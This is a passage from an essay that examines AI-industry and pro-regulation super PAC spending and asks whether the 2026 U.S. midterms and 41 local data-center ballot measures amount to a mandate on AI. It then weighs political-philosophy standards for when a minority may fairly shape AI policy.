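They did find persuasive effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. If they're right, Leading the Future was sensible to spend most of its money before the summer, and the $5 million for Graham was mostly wasted. The $8 million against Bores is harder to call a waste. But the experiments mostly measured the effect of a few extra contacts in a campaign already under way, so we can't infer from them what $23 million does in a single district.

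Donors want access to officials as well as election wins. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a liberal group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The group told about a third of the offices, chosen at random, that these people were donors and told the others only that they were constituents. Members of Congress and senior staff were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when their offices knew the attendees were donors.

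This is strong evidence that money gets people meetings, because the two groups of offices differed only in the content of the request they received. It doesn't show that anyone changed a vote after the meeting. Super PACs also can't give to candidates directly, so a politician's obligation to them is less definite than her obligation to a donor, though she will still know who paid for the advertisements supporting her.

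Evidence that money changes votes in Congress is weaker. A 2003 review of about 40 studies by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder found that in roughly three out of four cases, contributions either had no clear effect on legislators' votes or seemed to have the opposite effect to what the donor wanted. Richard Hall and Frank Wayman suggested in 1990 that researchers should look at committee work rather than votes, and found that contributions were correlated with how hard members worked on a bill in committee. A group that wants to stop a bill may need only a few friendly members who care enough to delay it.

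Safe seats may have been a reasonable choice for Leading the Future. It gave its candidates there more money than they needed to win, but many of them will be in Congress for a long time. If the group wanted access, it made more sense to fund near-certain winners than candidates who might lose.

### Intensity or wealth

In Hill's theory of elections, candidates can infer how much a donor cares only if they can judge what the donor gave up. A man worth $2 billion who gives $25 million gives 1.25 percent of his wealth, the same share as a household worth $200,000 that gives $2,500. Many ordinary people have given that much to a cause without any press coverage.

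The gift may be a profitable investment rather than a sacrifice. If strict AI rules would reduce the value of the donor's investments by $1 billion, and his $25 million lowers the chance of such rules by 3 percentage points, he can expect to come out $5 million ahead. He would make the same gift even if he had no feelings about AI. The size of a donation then shows how much money the donor has at stake, which is a kind of intensity, but it's impossible to separate this from how much he could afford to spend.

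Lofgren is probably much less rich than Amodei, so his $999,900 may be better evidence of conviction than Amodei's $1 million. But Lofgren works for a company that could gain from the rules his money supports, and mixed motives make his gift hard to interpret too.

The donors to Leading the Future are an intense minority, but the AI industry as a whole may not be. OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's giving. Ron Conway, the only named donor to the network who usually supports Democrats, distanced himself from it in October and said he wouldn't donate again. Four people gave 99 percent of the main committee's money, so the network's fundraising isn't evidence of how strongly the industry's thousands of engineers feel.

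The donors also differ from gun owners, whose influence came from votes, because most of the donors' influence comes from paying to amplify their views. Dahl worried about a large minority that stood to lose a great deal under majority rule, and his concern doesn't suggest that four people should prevail because they can pay for more advertisements.

### Does the objection apply to both sides?

Leading the Future's defenders can say the group is only taking part in politics like everyone else. The Supreme Court treats independent election spending as speech, so the donors have a legal right to do it. Zac Moffatt, one of the group's strategists, said it wanted to build a "deep bench" of lawmakers who understood the economic benefits of AI and the need for a clear national framework. Its spokesman Jesse Hunt argued after the election that AI rules need 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious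 about passing them should want a broad coalition. He has a point about the Senate, but a group that can help deny a bill its sixtieth vote is well placed to decide what the coalition agrees on.

Anthropic defends its spending as a response to the other side's, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" when "vast resources" had gone to groups that opposed regulation (WYSU, 2026). This is a reasonable answer to people who think Anthropic should unilaterally stop, but not to those who think no AI company should pay for election campaigns about AI. Some critics also suspect that Anthropic supports rules that would help its own business.

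Thomas, of Guardrails Alliance, said that her group wasn't trying to match its opponents "dollar for dollar" and wanted to be a "political home" for people who feared that AI companies were buying elections. That claim is more believable from a mixture of workers, unions and parents than it would be from either of the larger networks. But the group spent its money in the same ways as they did, including over $1 million against Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican who lost despite $590,428 in support from American Mission.

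Public First has one advantage over its rival, Leading the Future, because most Americans say they want more regulation of AI. The complaint that super PACs let a few rich people overrule the majority therefore applies much more strongly to Leading the Future. Both groups are open to the complaint that a few rich people shouldn't have this much influence over who gets elected. Public support for regulation doesn't resolve that complaint, because the public never chose which candidates Public First would support or which rules it would ask them for.

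The public also doesn't know who all the donors are. Carson and Stewart could answer part of the objection by naming the donors behind the half of Public First Action's $80 million that didn't come from Anthropic. Leading the Future could do the same for Build American AI.

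## Whether the 2026 elections gave a mandate on AI

Unlike donors, politicians who have just won an election can say that voters chose them. Democrats took both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, and by the next day Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wanted the new majority to begin by pausing advanced AI development and banning superintelligence. Her case is stronger if voters asked for these measures, but a vote for a candidate is very weak evidence of support for any one of the candidate's policies.

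### One vote for many policies

*Myth of the Presidential Mandate* (Dahl, 1990) begins with election night in 1980, when George H. W. Bush, the vice president-elect, announced that voters had given Ronald Reagan a mandate for peace, freedom, prosperity, opportunity and several other things. Reagan had won about 51 percent of the vote, and voters could not have backed some items on Bush's list and rejected others.

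A candidate can even win easily while most voters reject each of her promises. Suppose there are 100 voters, and one candidate wants to pause data center construction, repeal tariffs and expand public health insurance, while her opponent is against all three.

| Voters | Issue that decides their vote | Pause data centers | Repeal tariffs | Expand insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Data centers | For | Against | Against |
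| 25 | Tariffs | Against | For | Against |
| 25 | Insurance | Against | Against | For |
| 25 | Any of them | Against | Against | Against |

The candidate wins by 75 votes to 25, though each of her policies has only 25 supporters. If she claims a mandate for the pause, she is counting 50 people who voted for her in spite of it. Real electorates aren't divided this way, and most Americans do want more regulation of AI. But we know that from polls, and we couldn't tell it from a win like hers, because she could get the same 75 votes whether or not most voters supported the pause.

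A midterm is even harder to interpret, because no candidate runs nationally. The Nation's *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* describes rival plans from two prominent House Democrats, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna. The party's House leader still hadn't organized a common position in October, according to Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*.

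Texans had the same problem on a single ballot. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, promised to halt all data center approvals until the legislature passed protections. James Talarico, who won the Senate seat, said his plan would balance "welcoming those investments" with protecting workers, according to Tom's Guide's *Here's what James Talarico, Abdul El-Sayed and other US midterm election winners* (2026). Anyone who voted for both Democrats backed a halt in one race and rules without a halt in the other.

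### When legislators believe in a mandate

In *Mandate Politics* (2006), Lawrence Grossback, David Peterson and James Stimson looked at whether members of Congress behaved as if voters had sent a message. They compared how members voted after an election with how they usually voted. After the elections of 1964, 1980 and 1994, many members moved toward the winning side. The shift lasted some months, long enough to help pass important laws, and then members returned to their usual voting patterns.

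In their account, a mandate is a shared interpretation of an election result. It forms when the result is bigger than people expected and journalists and politicians, including some on the losing side, agree about what it meant. A legislator who accepts the interpretation worries that her own voters will punish her for ignoring it.

Evidence that members of Congress respond to perceived mandates is often read as a reply to Dahl, who called the presidential mandate a myth. Both can be right, because legislators can act on a mistaken belief that voters endorsed a policy. In the 1994 midterm, Republicans ran on a list of bills called the Contract with America. Polls at the time found that most Americans had never heard of it, yet members of Congress voted for a while as though the country had endorsed it. The 2026 elections could likewise change AI law even if few voters had AI in mind.

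### What voters told the exit poll

In the NBC News exit poll, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor. That total of 56 percent was well below the share for corruption or the cost of living. About nine in ten voters called each of those at least a major factor, according to CBS News (2026).

Voters could call as many issues crucial or major as they liked. If 56 percent chose AI and data centers and 90 percent chose the cost of living, at least 46 percent must have chosen both, which is at least four in five of those who chose AI and data centers. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that when an NBC poll in October asked for the single most important issue, only 3 percent picked AI data centers.

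The exit poll question also combined data centers and AI. A voter who hates the noise from a nearby data center and a voter who fears losing control of AI would both have answered "crucial", so the total doesn't show how many voters held each concern. News reports then presented the result as if it were about only one of the two subjects. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* gives the 23 percent as the share who found data centers crucial, while the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies, poll shows* (2026) says that about a quarter found AI crucial. Both figures probably describe the same respondents, because the news organizations appear to have shared one large survey, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

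Some reports say 57 percent of voters thought AI would do more to hurt society than help it, while the Los Angeles Times says about 6 in 10. Both figures come from the shared survey, and the second is the first rounded. The October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post also found 57 percent, but it was a separate survey.

Pollsters' summaries give AI a modest role. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes data centers as a major factor for over half of voters, though "not the most crucial issue". In its main account of how Democrats won, CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump" and pointed to inflation, tariffs, immigration enforcement and the war with Iran. It didn't mention AI. Just over half of voters also disliked the Democratic Party, so many who voted for it can't have been endorsing its whole program.

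### Eight points of margin

Voters who called AI and data centers crucial chose Democrats over Republicans by 66 to 31. They therefore contributed this much to the Democrats' national lead:

23% × (66% − 31%) = 8 points

The 8 points measure how these people voted, so they don't prove that AI won the election by itself, although campaigners could easily present them that way. The effect of AI depends on how these people would have voted otherwise. If they would have split 64 to 33 in an election where nobody mentioned AI, they would have contributed about 7.1 points anyway, and AI added only 0.9. AI would account for the full 8 points only if they would otherwise have split evenly.

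The same calculation gives silly results for other issues. About 6 in 10 of those who called the cost of living crucial or major voted for Democrats. If nearly all the rest voted Republican, the group as a whole contributed about 18 points. The 8 and 18 points cannot be added together, because more than half of the first group must also belong to the second.

The vote split also gives reason to doubt that AI moved many of these voters. Business Standard's *Why Democrats' win in US midterms could spell trouble* reports that Democrats won 65 percent of the full 56 percent who called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor. That implies they won about 64 percent of those who answered "major", compared with 66 percent of those who answered "crucial". If worry about AI had been pulling people toward the Democrats, the most worried should have moved furthest, but the two groups voted almost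 identically. This is only a hint, since people may differ in what they mean by "major" and "crucial".

### Other ways to explain the result

Democrats may have been more likely to say that AI mattered to them. Concern about AI rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans between 2023 and 2026, while a Republican president championed the industry. Someone who was always going to vote against Trump could have come to see AI as one more reason to do so.

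Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 voters used their vote for Congress partly to express opposition to Trump, and just under 2 in 10 to express support.

Anger about data centers might also be part of anger about prices. Chris Johnson, a Republican strategist who works on energy, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers weren't the most salient issue but got "wrapped up" in the conversation about affordability. On this view, Republicans did lose votes over data centers, mostly because of electricity bills.

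Advertising could have affected the survey answers too. International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* cites an estimate by the ad-tracking firm AdImpact that campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on general election ads about data centers, nearly all of them negative. People who had watched these ads for two months could easily say that data centers mattered, whether or not the ads had changed their vote.

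The best evidence that the issue changed votes is an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, which the researchers describe in an article republished by Talking Points Memo (2026). Among people who opposed having a data center in their community, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25 percent for the Republican. Opponents still leaned Democratic after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. But an independent voter furious about her electricity bill might oppose data centers and also vote against the party in power, without either causing the other. In the article, the researchers don't mention adjusting for views of the economy or of Trump.

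Other evidence points the opposite way. Most Republicans in the exit poll opposed a data center in their area but voted for Republican candidates anyway, so the issue wasn't enough to make them switch parties. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Its writer suggests that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so Democrats differed less from their opponents on the issue. Democrats may also have turned to the issue in places where they were already struggling.

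Texas shows how that contrast can disappear. Governor Greg Abbott had wanted the state to be the center of AI development, but during the campaign he announced that it would stop issuing data center permits. Hinojosa called this a pause "in name only". Voters who took Abbott at his word could get a pause from either candidate, and voters who wanted more data centers had nobody to vote for. The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that two candidates competing for the same votes tend to take similar positions. When they do, the result is nearly useless as evidence of what voters want on that issue.

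Researchers could learn more by comparing similar towns with and without a proposed data center, and checking whether Republican candidates lost more ground in the towns that had one. A simpler method, which Kelley relied on, is to ask voters to explain in their own words why they chose a candidate, and count how many mention AI.

### Forty towns and one question

Local ballot measures avoid most of this difficulty because voters decided only one proposal in each. Their results are much better evidence of a public choice than any candidate's victory.

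The reported counts differ. The Free Press Journal cites a tally by Ballotpedia and CNBC of 41 local measures in ten states, with voters siding against the industry in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects, including data centers. Reason reported the day after the election that the industry had won two. Late on election night, the news service Stateline reported 33 restrictions passed or leading and about a dozen uncounted. That comes to about 45, so the tracker it used must have included measures that the others left out. About 40 out of 41 seems to be the best figure, though some results weren't final when reporters published them.

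The measures included permanent bans, temporary moratoriums, limits on energy use, rules requiring a local vote before construction, and advisory votes that only urged officials to act. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. At least 14 Ohio municipalities approved bans or restrictions, eight in Maine approved moratoriums, and Emporia, Kansas, banned "high-impact" data centers. These were all local decisions, although Talking Points Memo's phrase "the outright ban on data center construction in Ohio" sounds like it describes a statewide law. Talking Points Memo also lists a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage, so the tally may not be limited to data centers.

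In a town that passed a binding ban, officials have a mandate in the ordinary sense, since most of the people who voted chose that policy. It is harder to infer a national mandate from these votes, because the questions tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized or local officials sympathize. Opponents could therefore win in 40 of 41 places even if the country were evenly split.

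A town that turns down a data center also gives up less than the country would by turning down AI. In a CBS News poll earlier in the year, more people thought a data center would be good for local tax revenue than bad, so voters who said no were probably turning down some money. But they weren't giving up AI, because the company can build in the next state and everyone in town can still use a chatbot.

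Americans oppose new data centers nationwide almost as widely as they oppose them nearby. American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) cites an ABC News poll in which 72 percent opposed building data centers in their own community and 66 percent opposed building more of them anywhere in the United States. Sanders and others who want a national moratorium can fairly cite this poll, although people who say they "oppose" data centers in a poll haven't weighed the downsides of stopping construction.

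### Why people oppose data centers

The August survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment, such as water use | 28% |
| Quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Distrust of AI or the AI industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

The article doesn't make clear whether these are shares of everyone surveyed or only of the 65 percent who opposed a data center. One opponent in five mentioned distrust of AI if they are shares of everyone, or about one in eight if they are shares of opponents. Either way, most people gave reasons that would apply equally to a large factory or a chemical plant.

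Even the AI category is broad. One person in it wanted AI "better regulated" and proven safe before companies deployed it on a massive scale, which is close to what AI safety campaigners want. Others may have been thinking of job losses or billionaires they dislike. None of the categories is specifically about catastrophic risk.

However, people don't always mention everything that shapes their opinions. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed a local data center, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. General unease about AI may make people notice a data center's noise and water use. Partisanship could also explain the pattern, since Democrats are more likely both to worry about AI and to oppose data centers.

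Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represent voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI as well as their worries about energy prices. Talarico similarly said that data centers bring together the cost of living, corruption and AI. That may be why the issue works so well for candidates, but it makes the votes harder to interpret, because even a vote on a single question can reflect half a dozen reasons.

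Pollsters could test why people oppose data centers by describing the same one to two groups, telling one group that it trains AI models and the other that it stores bank records and family photos. Both descriptions would give the same water use, noise and jobs. If the two groups opposed it about equally, the local votes would have little to do with AI. Pollsters could also tell half the sample that the company would pay for all its power and recycle its water, and see who still objected.

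### Who claimed a mandate

Sanders cited the local measures and wrote "National data center moratorium now", according to Business Standard. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, answered Ansari's call for a pause with "Yes!" He also called the results an early tremor of "a much bigger AI earthquake" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*). Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would need to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas Democrats would be printing.

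These politicians ask for very different things. Markey needs no mandate on AI, because a congressional majority can hold investigations on almost anything. Sanders is extending local decisions to the whole country, with some support from national polls. Ansari's claim has the least support. No measure on any of the trackers' lists addressed advanced AI development or superintelligence, and most people who voted against data centers did so for other reasons. She could cite polls that show support for a pause, though those polls have problems, but the election adds almost no further evidence.

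Adam Kovacevich runs Chamber of Progress, a center-left policy group that technology companies help fund. He told Nazzaro and Frazin that the election was a referendum on Trump and his economy, and that calling it an AI election or a data center election was "just wish-casting". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the exit poll mostly supports him. However, 76 percent of voters in the poll opposed a data center in their community, so it doesn't show that voters were content with the industry.

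Some people made claims that ran against their interests or sympathies. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist who helps lead a large firm's technology practice, told Miller and colleagues that AI and data centers were certainly a factor and that her party's "beat China" message didn't resonate. The writer in Reason, a libertarian magazine, likes data centers but concluded that they had hurt Republicans. He also thought it would be silly to credit such a lopsided result to one issue. Steinhauser, who wants strict rules, conceded that Abbott lost by too much for a tougher stance on data centers to have clearly saved him.

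*Mandate Politics* argues that a mandate takes hold when the losers start to believe in it. On that account, concessions like Joynes's matter more than Casar's enthusiasm. Some investors acted as if they already believed in a mandate. Shares in CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI, fell about 9 percent the day after the election, although AI stocks had also been falling in October. Trump hasn't conceded anything, and days after the vote he threatened to penalize American companies that build data centers abroad.

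### What legislators have done since

The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so most activity so far consists of plans. American Journal News, a progressive outlet, reports that at least a dozen Democrats have proposed or endorsed bans on building data centers on public land. Representative Maxine Dexter of Oregon introduced one on 11 November, and Senator Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada, who will lead the Senate's energy committee, is working on another. These proposals fairly closely match voters' objections and are much narrower than a national moratorium.

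Business Today's *Tough regulations ahead?* reports that Senator Chuck Schumer, the expected majority leader, listed protecting consumers from data centers' energy costs among his priorities. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts plans a bill on independent safety evaluations of AI models. Her proposal is the closest to what AI safety groups want. It has little connection to anything on the ballot, though polls show strong support for testing.

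The more drastic bills predate the election. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), a scathing attack on them, describes two. One would bar construction of large AI data centers until Congress passes laws that require federal approval of AI products, share the gains from AI with workers, and give every community a veto. The other is the pause and superintelligence ban that Sanders and Casar proposed in September. The pause would cover all AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of computing power and would last until a new federal department had written rules for them.

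By early November the first bill had 20 co-sponsors in the House and the second had 12, and neither had received a hearing. Only about one in ten House Democrats had signed on to the first, so most of the party had not sought a mandate for these policies.

Companies have also responded. Within two days of the election, OpenAI promised to pay the full electricity and infrastructure costs of its data centers and to protect the environment around them, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Future of data centers in question*. If it keeps that promise and other companies do the same, many people who voted for local restrictions would get much of what they wanted. This would not address the demand for safer AI that some campaigners see in the same votes.

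Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least four Republican votes to reach the 60 required to end debate on most bills. Trump has repeatedly opposed mandatory federal limits on AI, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of the House and 67 senators, including at least eleven Republicans. If Grossback and his colleagues are right, and if Republicans come to see the election as a message about AI, some of them should vote in early 2027 for AI restrictions they would normally oppose, then gradually return to their usual positions within the year.

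## Tests for telling legitimate pressure from faction

If Congress passes AI restrictions in 2027, a small number of campaigners will have helped shape them, and an even smaller number of donors will have tried to weaken them. Political philosophers disagree about when a minority may fairly have this much influence. Some would give more power to people with more at stake, while others would give everyone equal power and let people gain influence only by persuading others.

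### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey hold that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it, meaning how much it affects their interests. Strong feeling alone does not entitle anyone to more power. In the example of the hundred citizens, each of the forty who would really lose 3 units gets three votes, so policy A passes by 120 to 60. If everyone votes for their own interests, this method always picks the option with the smaller total loss.

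Brighouse and Fleurbaey's main argument is that it's disrespectful to let people with little at stake overrule people whose lives the decision would change. They think equal votes show equal respect when people have about the same at stake, as they do in most national elections. They point out that democracies already give more say to people with more at stake to some extent, since towns settle local matters and individuals choose their own religion.

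But somebody has to measure the stakes, and rich people seem to have more at stake. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) also defends weighting votes by stakes, but argues that having more money at stake doesn't mean having a stronger interest. That's right, since a dollar matters less to someone richer, but it makes stakes harder to measure, because an official can count dollars much more easily than she can compare lives.

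### Equal say and fair terms

In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) defends an equal say for everyone. Citizens of a modern state share its laws, courts and schools, so he thinks they have roughly equal stakes in how their society develops overall. They also disagree about what justice requires. When each has an equal say, all can see that the others are treating them as equals.

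Brighouse and Fleurbaey object that on any single issue, equal votes can let many people with small stakes outvote a few with large ones. Christiano does make an exception for groups that almost never get their way in any vote, and suggests giving them partial self-government or strong rights to be consulted. But AI campaigners aren't such a group, because many of them win on other issues. Self-government wouldn't help them either, since a pause that applied only to people who wanted one would be useless.

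Beitz's *Political Equality* (1989) calls for fair terms of participation, which needn't mean equal influence. Peter explains in *The Political Egalitarian's Dilemma* that "fair terms" can be interpreted in many ways. For Beitz, terms are fair if nobody could reasonably object to them, given everyone's interest in recognition as an equal, in equitable treatment, and in a public debate good enough to inform their choices. This standard allows for complaints that counting votes would miss, such as who can afford advertising. It is also vague, since a donor can object that spending limits stop him from informing voters, while a voter can object that without limits she hears only from donors.

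Equal influence is probably impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* reports the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's argument that people who argue well and are keener to take part will always have more influence than others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept this kind of inequality. They consider extra influence fair when it comes from giving reasons that listeners accept on reflection, but not when it comes from fame, manipulation, threats, bribes or the leverage of a large organization.

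By this standard, a nurse who convinces a senator that a hospital's AI system makes mistakes has used her influence fairly. The extra attention that Prince Harry's signature brought to the Statement on Superintelligence was less fair. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that nobody could adjust votes to correct for all such unfairness, and that preventing people from gaining leverage by organizing would harm freedom of association.

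### Reasons that others can assess

Deliberative theorists consider giving reasons central to democracy. According to Peter, the philosopher Joshua Cohen thinks people should justify their proposals to everyone by appealing to the common good, not to private interests. A campaigner for safety tests would have to explain what could go wrong and how the tests would catch it. She couldn't rely on how frightened she is, because fear isn't evidence, just as Jones argued that strong belief isn't. An AI company couldn't rely on the profits it would lose, but it could argue that tests would delay useful medicines.

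This standard suits a dispute in which much depends on facts, but people often still disagree after hearing each other's reasons, and then they have to vote. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry also questions why reasons must be acceptable to everyone. If everyone can take part and get a reasonable hearing, I can reject your argument without treating you as my inferior.

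Peter also argues that deliberation is fair only if people can take part as equals. If the state gives everyone the same formal chance to speak, a worker who can't follow a technical bill will have less influence than an engineer who can. If the state tries to make everyone equally able to take part, it first has to decide contested questions that people would otherwise debate, such as what schools should teach about AI and how much airtime each side deserves.

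A more modest standard seems right. Campaigners don't have to convince everybody, but they should give reasons that a stranger could check.

### Dependence on funders

A politician can also give a group influence because she needs its money. Lessig (2015) argues in *Corrupt and Unequal, Both* that members of Congress should depend on the people alone but have come to depend on a few funders as well, so the system can go wrong even if nobody takes a bribe. He compares this to an apartment whose heating responds partly to the thermostat next door.

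Lessig's main example is the Texas law of the 1920s that let only white people vote in Democratic primaries. Even if Black Texans had been free to vote in the general election, they would have had to choose from candidates white voters had already picked. Lessig thinks candidates now face a "Green Primary", in which they have to raise enough money for anyone to take them seriously. In 2014, fewer than 2 percent of Americans gave to federal campaigns, and the top 100 donors gave almost as much as the bottom 4.75 million.

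The AI super PACs fit this description well, since they spent most of their money in actual primaries. A candidate who expects to face $8 million in attack spending may need a group willing to spend as much on her side.

The law professor Richard Hasen objected that Lessig's complaint is really about inequality, which the Supreme Court doesn't accept as a reason to limit campaign spending. In *Corruption Temptation*, Charles (2014) likewise thought Lessig had been tempted into calling the problem corruption, and warned that reformers can't find a solution if they aren't sure what the problem is. Lessig had denied in *What an Originalist Would Understand "Corruption" to Mean* (2014) that his argument was a version of the equality argument, but a year later he accepted that the system is corrupt because it treats citizens unequally.

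The label matters more in court than in judging AI campaigns. Lessig's standard gives a reason to treat gun owners' votes and four donors' money differently, even if a senator fears both equally. But it can't show which group has the better policy. Politicians also depend on newspapers, volunteers and endorsements, which some citizens can supply more easily than others.

### If everyone's life is at stake

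Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give an activist who thinks about extinction from AI every day and a man who has never heard of it equal votes on the question, as Christiano would. Extinction would kill them both, so they have the same stake in preventing it. Proportionality therefore gives no extra votes to people who fear an AI catastrophe, even though no stake could be bigger than human extinction.

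Patients could get more votes than either. Suppose there are 1,000 people, and a pause would lower everyone's chance of dying from AI by 1 percentage point. Twenty of them have a fatal disease, and the pause would lower their chance of getting an AI-designed cure in time by 20 points. Each patient is then 19 points worse off overall:

For the pause: 980 × 0.01 = 9.8

Against the pause: 20 × 0.19 = 3.8

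The pause wins, though each patient's vote counts 19 times as much as an activist's. If the pause lowered the risk from AI by only 0.1 points, the totals would be about 1 for it and 4 against, so the 20 patients would outvote everyone else. The two sides would tie if it lowered the risk by 0.4 points.

Somebody therefore has to estimate the risk before anyone can count the votes, and the two sides disagree about that risk. Critics of proportionality say that if officials could measure stakes, they wouldn't need a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that officials often know roughly how much a decision matters to people, but not which option they prefer. With AI catastrophe, officials know that people would rather not die, but nobody knows how much a pause would help. If people could use their own estimates, the most alarmed would get the most votes.

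The same reasoning applies to income. A programmer who would lose her job because of a pause has more income at stake than an activist whose job is safe, and an illustrator whose work AI is replacing may stand to lose just as much without a pause.

Activists sometimes say they also speak for future generations, who can't vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey agree that somebody should represent future people, but would leave this to the whole electorate rather than a special group. This seems wise, because people who oppose a pause can also claim to speak for future people, who might want the cures that AI could bring.

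Foreigners have a stronger complaint. If AI could kill everyone, a farmer in Kenya has as much at stake in American AI rules as a voter in Ohio, but no vote on them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think problems like this call for some kind of world government. Christiano would for now have governments negotiate on their citizens' behalf. Neither proposal would give American activists a larger say.

### A temporary veto

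The best argument for giving a worried minority special power is that some mistakes are permanent. A company that waits a year to release a system that turns out to be safe can still release it afterwards, but releasing a system that kills everyone can't be undone.

Suppose waiting a year means losing 15 units of benefit. The system has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that does 10,000 units of harm, and a year of testing would reveal a dangerous system 20 percent of the time. Waiting then prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.20 × 10,000 = 20 units, which is more than the 15 units lost, so it is worthwhile. If the chance of disaster were 0.5 percent, waiting would prevent an expected loss of only 10 units and wouldn't be worthwhile. If testing couldn't reveal anything, waiting would only postpone the disaster.

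But this is a reason for everyone to wait, including the majority. To justify a minority veto, we also need to believe that most people would ignore a small chance of disaster and that the minority would judge that risk better. Some organizations do let a few people stop something that others want to continue. Toyota, for example, lets any assembly-line worker pull a cord that can halt production. This works well because a supervisor comes straight away to check, and everyone wants to build good cars.

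Almost any group could claim a veto by arguing that the harm it fears is irreversible. Patients who might die during a pause in AI development could demand a veto over the pause. People who think China would use an AI lead to dominate the world could say that falling behind is irreversible. Opponents of abortion or vaccines could make the same kind of claim. If ten groups each got a one-year veto and used them in turn, they could hold up a project for ten years.

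Christiano doubts that giving power to an even smaller minority would reliably protect anyone's rights from a majority. He would let courts overrule a legislature that clearly violates basic rights, if they do so reliably. Even if building dangerous AI violates everyone's right to life, as someone could argue, the danger is far too disputed for the violation to be clear.

A veto over legislation could also help opponents of regulation, because companies don't need a new law to build powerful systems, and 41 senators can already block most restrictions. A veto meant to prevent catastrophe would have to apply to a company's decision to train or release a system.

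Denmark's constitution lets a third of the members of parliament delay a bill that takes private property until voters have elected a new parliament and it has passed the bill again. Voters choose the members who can use this power, and can respond before the final decision. *When Should the Majority Rule?* (2025) argues that some limits on majorities protect democracy while others undermine it. Denmark's temporary delay seems closer to the first kind than a veto that a minority could renew forever.

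Elected representatives might have the power to delay a particular AI system once, for a few months, if independent experts found credible evidence of irreversible harm. That delay would be defensible because of the evidence. The minority's strength of feeling wouldn't justify it, or an indefinite pause on all advanced AI.

### Five questions for five campaigns

These standards suggest five questions to ask about a campaign. A group that wants a final decision needs better answers than one that wants a hearing.

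| Campaign | What does it want? | Who would bear the cost? | Who pays, and do they say so? | Can opponents answer? | Could people undo the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street protest for a pause | A delay, though a march can only win a hearing | AI companies, and people who would gain from faster progress | Small groups with modest budgets; donors not always clear | Yes, easily | They could end a pause, but not reverse deaths during it |
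| Employees' letter | A hearing about the pace of AI | The signers, and later AI companies and users if lawmakers act | A letter needs hardly any money | Yes, but outsiders can't check confidential claims | Yes, because a letter decides nothing |
| Town opposing a data center | A final decision about local land | The developer, local taxpayers and some people elsewhere | Varies from town to town | Yes, before the vote | Usually, by voting again |
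| Leading the Future | Friendly lawmakers, and national rules that override stronger state laws | People whom stronger rules would have protected | Four people gave 99 percent of its main committee's money; its nonprofit needn't name donors | Only at great expense | Yes, but changing a national law is hard |
| Public First | Friendly lawmakers, and stricter rules | AI developers, chip sellers and perhaps their customers | Anthropic gave about half; most other original donors are unknown | Only at great expense | Yes, but changing a national law is hard |

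Most of the questions are about how a group applies pressure, and only the one about cost bears on whether the group is a faction in Madison's sense.

A street protest calling for a pause in AI development is legitimate pressure. The pause would place a heavy burden on other people, but the protesters can't impose it, and anyone can publicly disagree with them. They deserve a hearing, and they have a decent claim to a place on the agenda because most people share their general worry, but they don't have a right to the pause itself. The judgment would change if they blockaded a laboratory until it agreed to stop, because they would then be forcing a decision on others without persuading them.

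A reader who expects a catastrophe within a few years may think a hearing is far too little. A reader with a sick child may think it misleading to call a pause "temporary" if it lasts until somebody proves AI safe, which may never be possible. Both have a point about what they could lose, but neither has shown that their estimate of the risk should decide the matter for everyone.

The employees' letter has an even better claim to a hearing, because its signers may know things that the public and Congress don't, but that doesn't entitle them to decide. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that expertise gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests, though experts may well persuade more people than others do. An engineer can tell us how often a system deceives its testers, but she has no special knowledge of how much risk the rest of us should accept for new medicines.

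People could reasonably disagree about how much weight to give claims that the signers can't fully explain. If the letter changes a legislator's mind, deliberative theorists would want her to be persuaded by the evidence rather than by the signers' jobs at famous companies. Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider reputation an unfair source of influence. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting employees who speak out and questioning them in private, with access to the test results.

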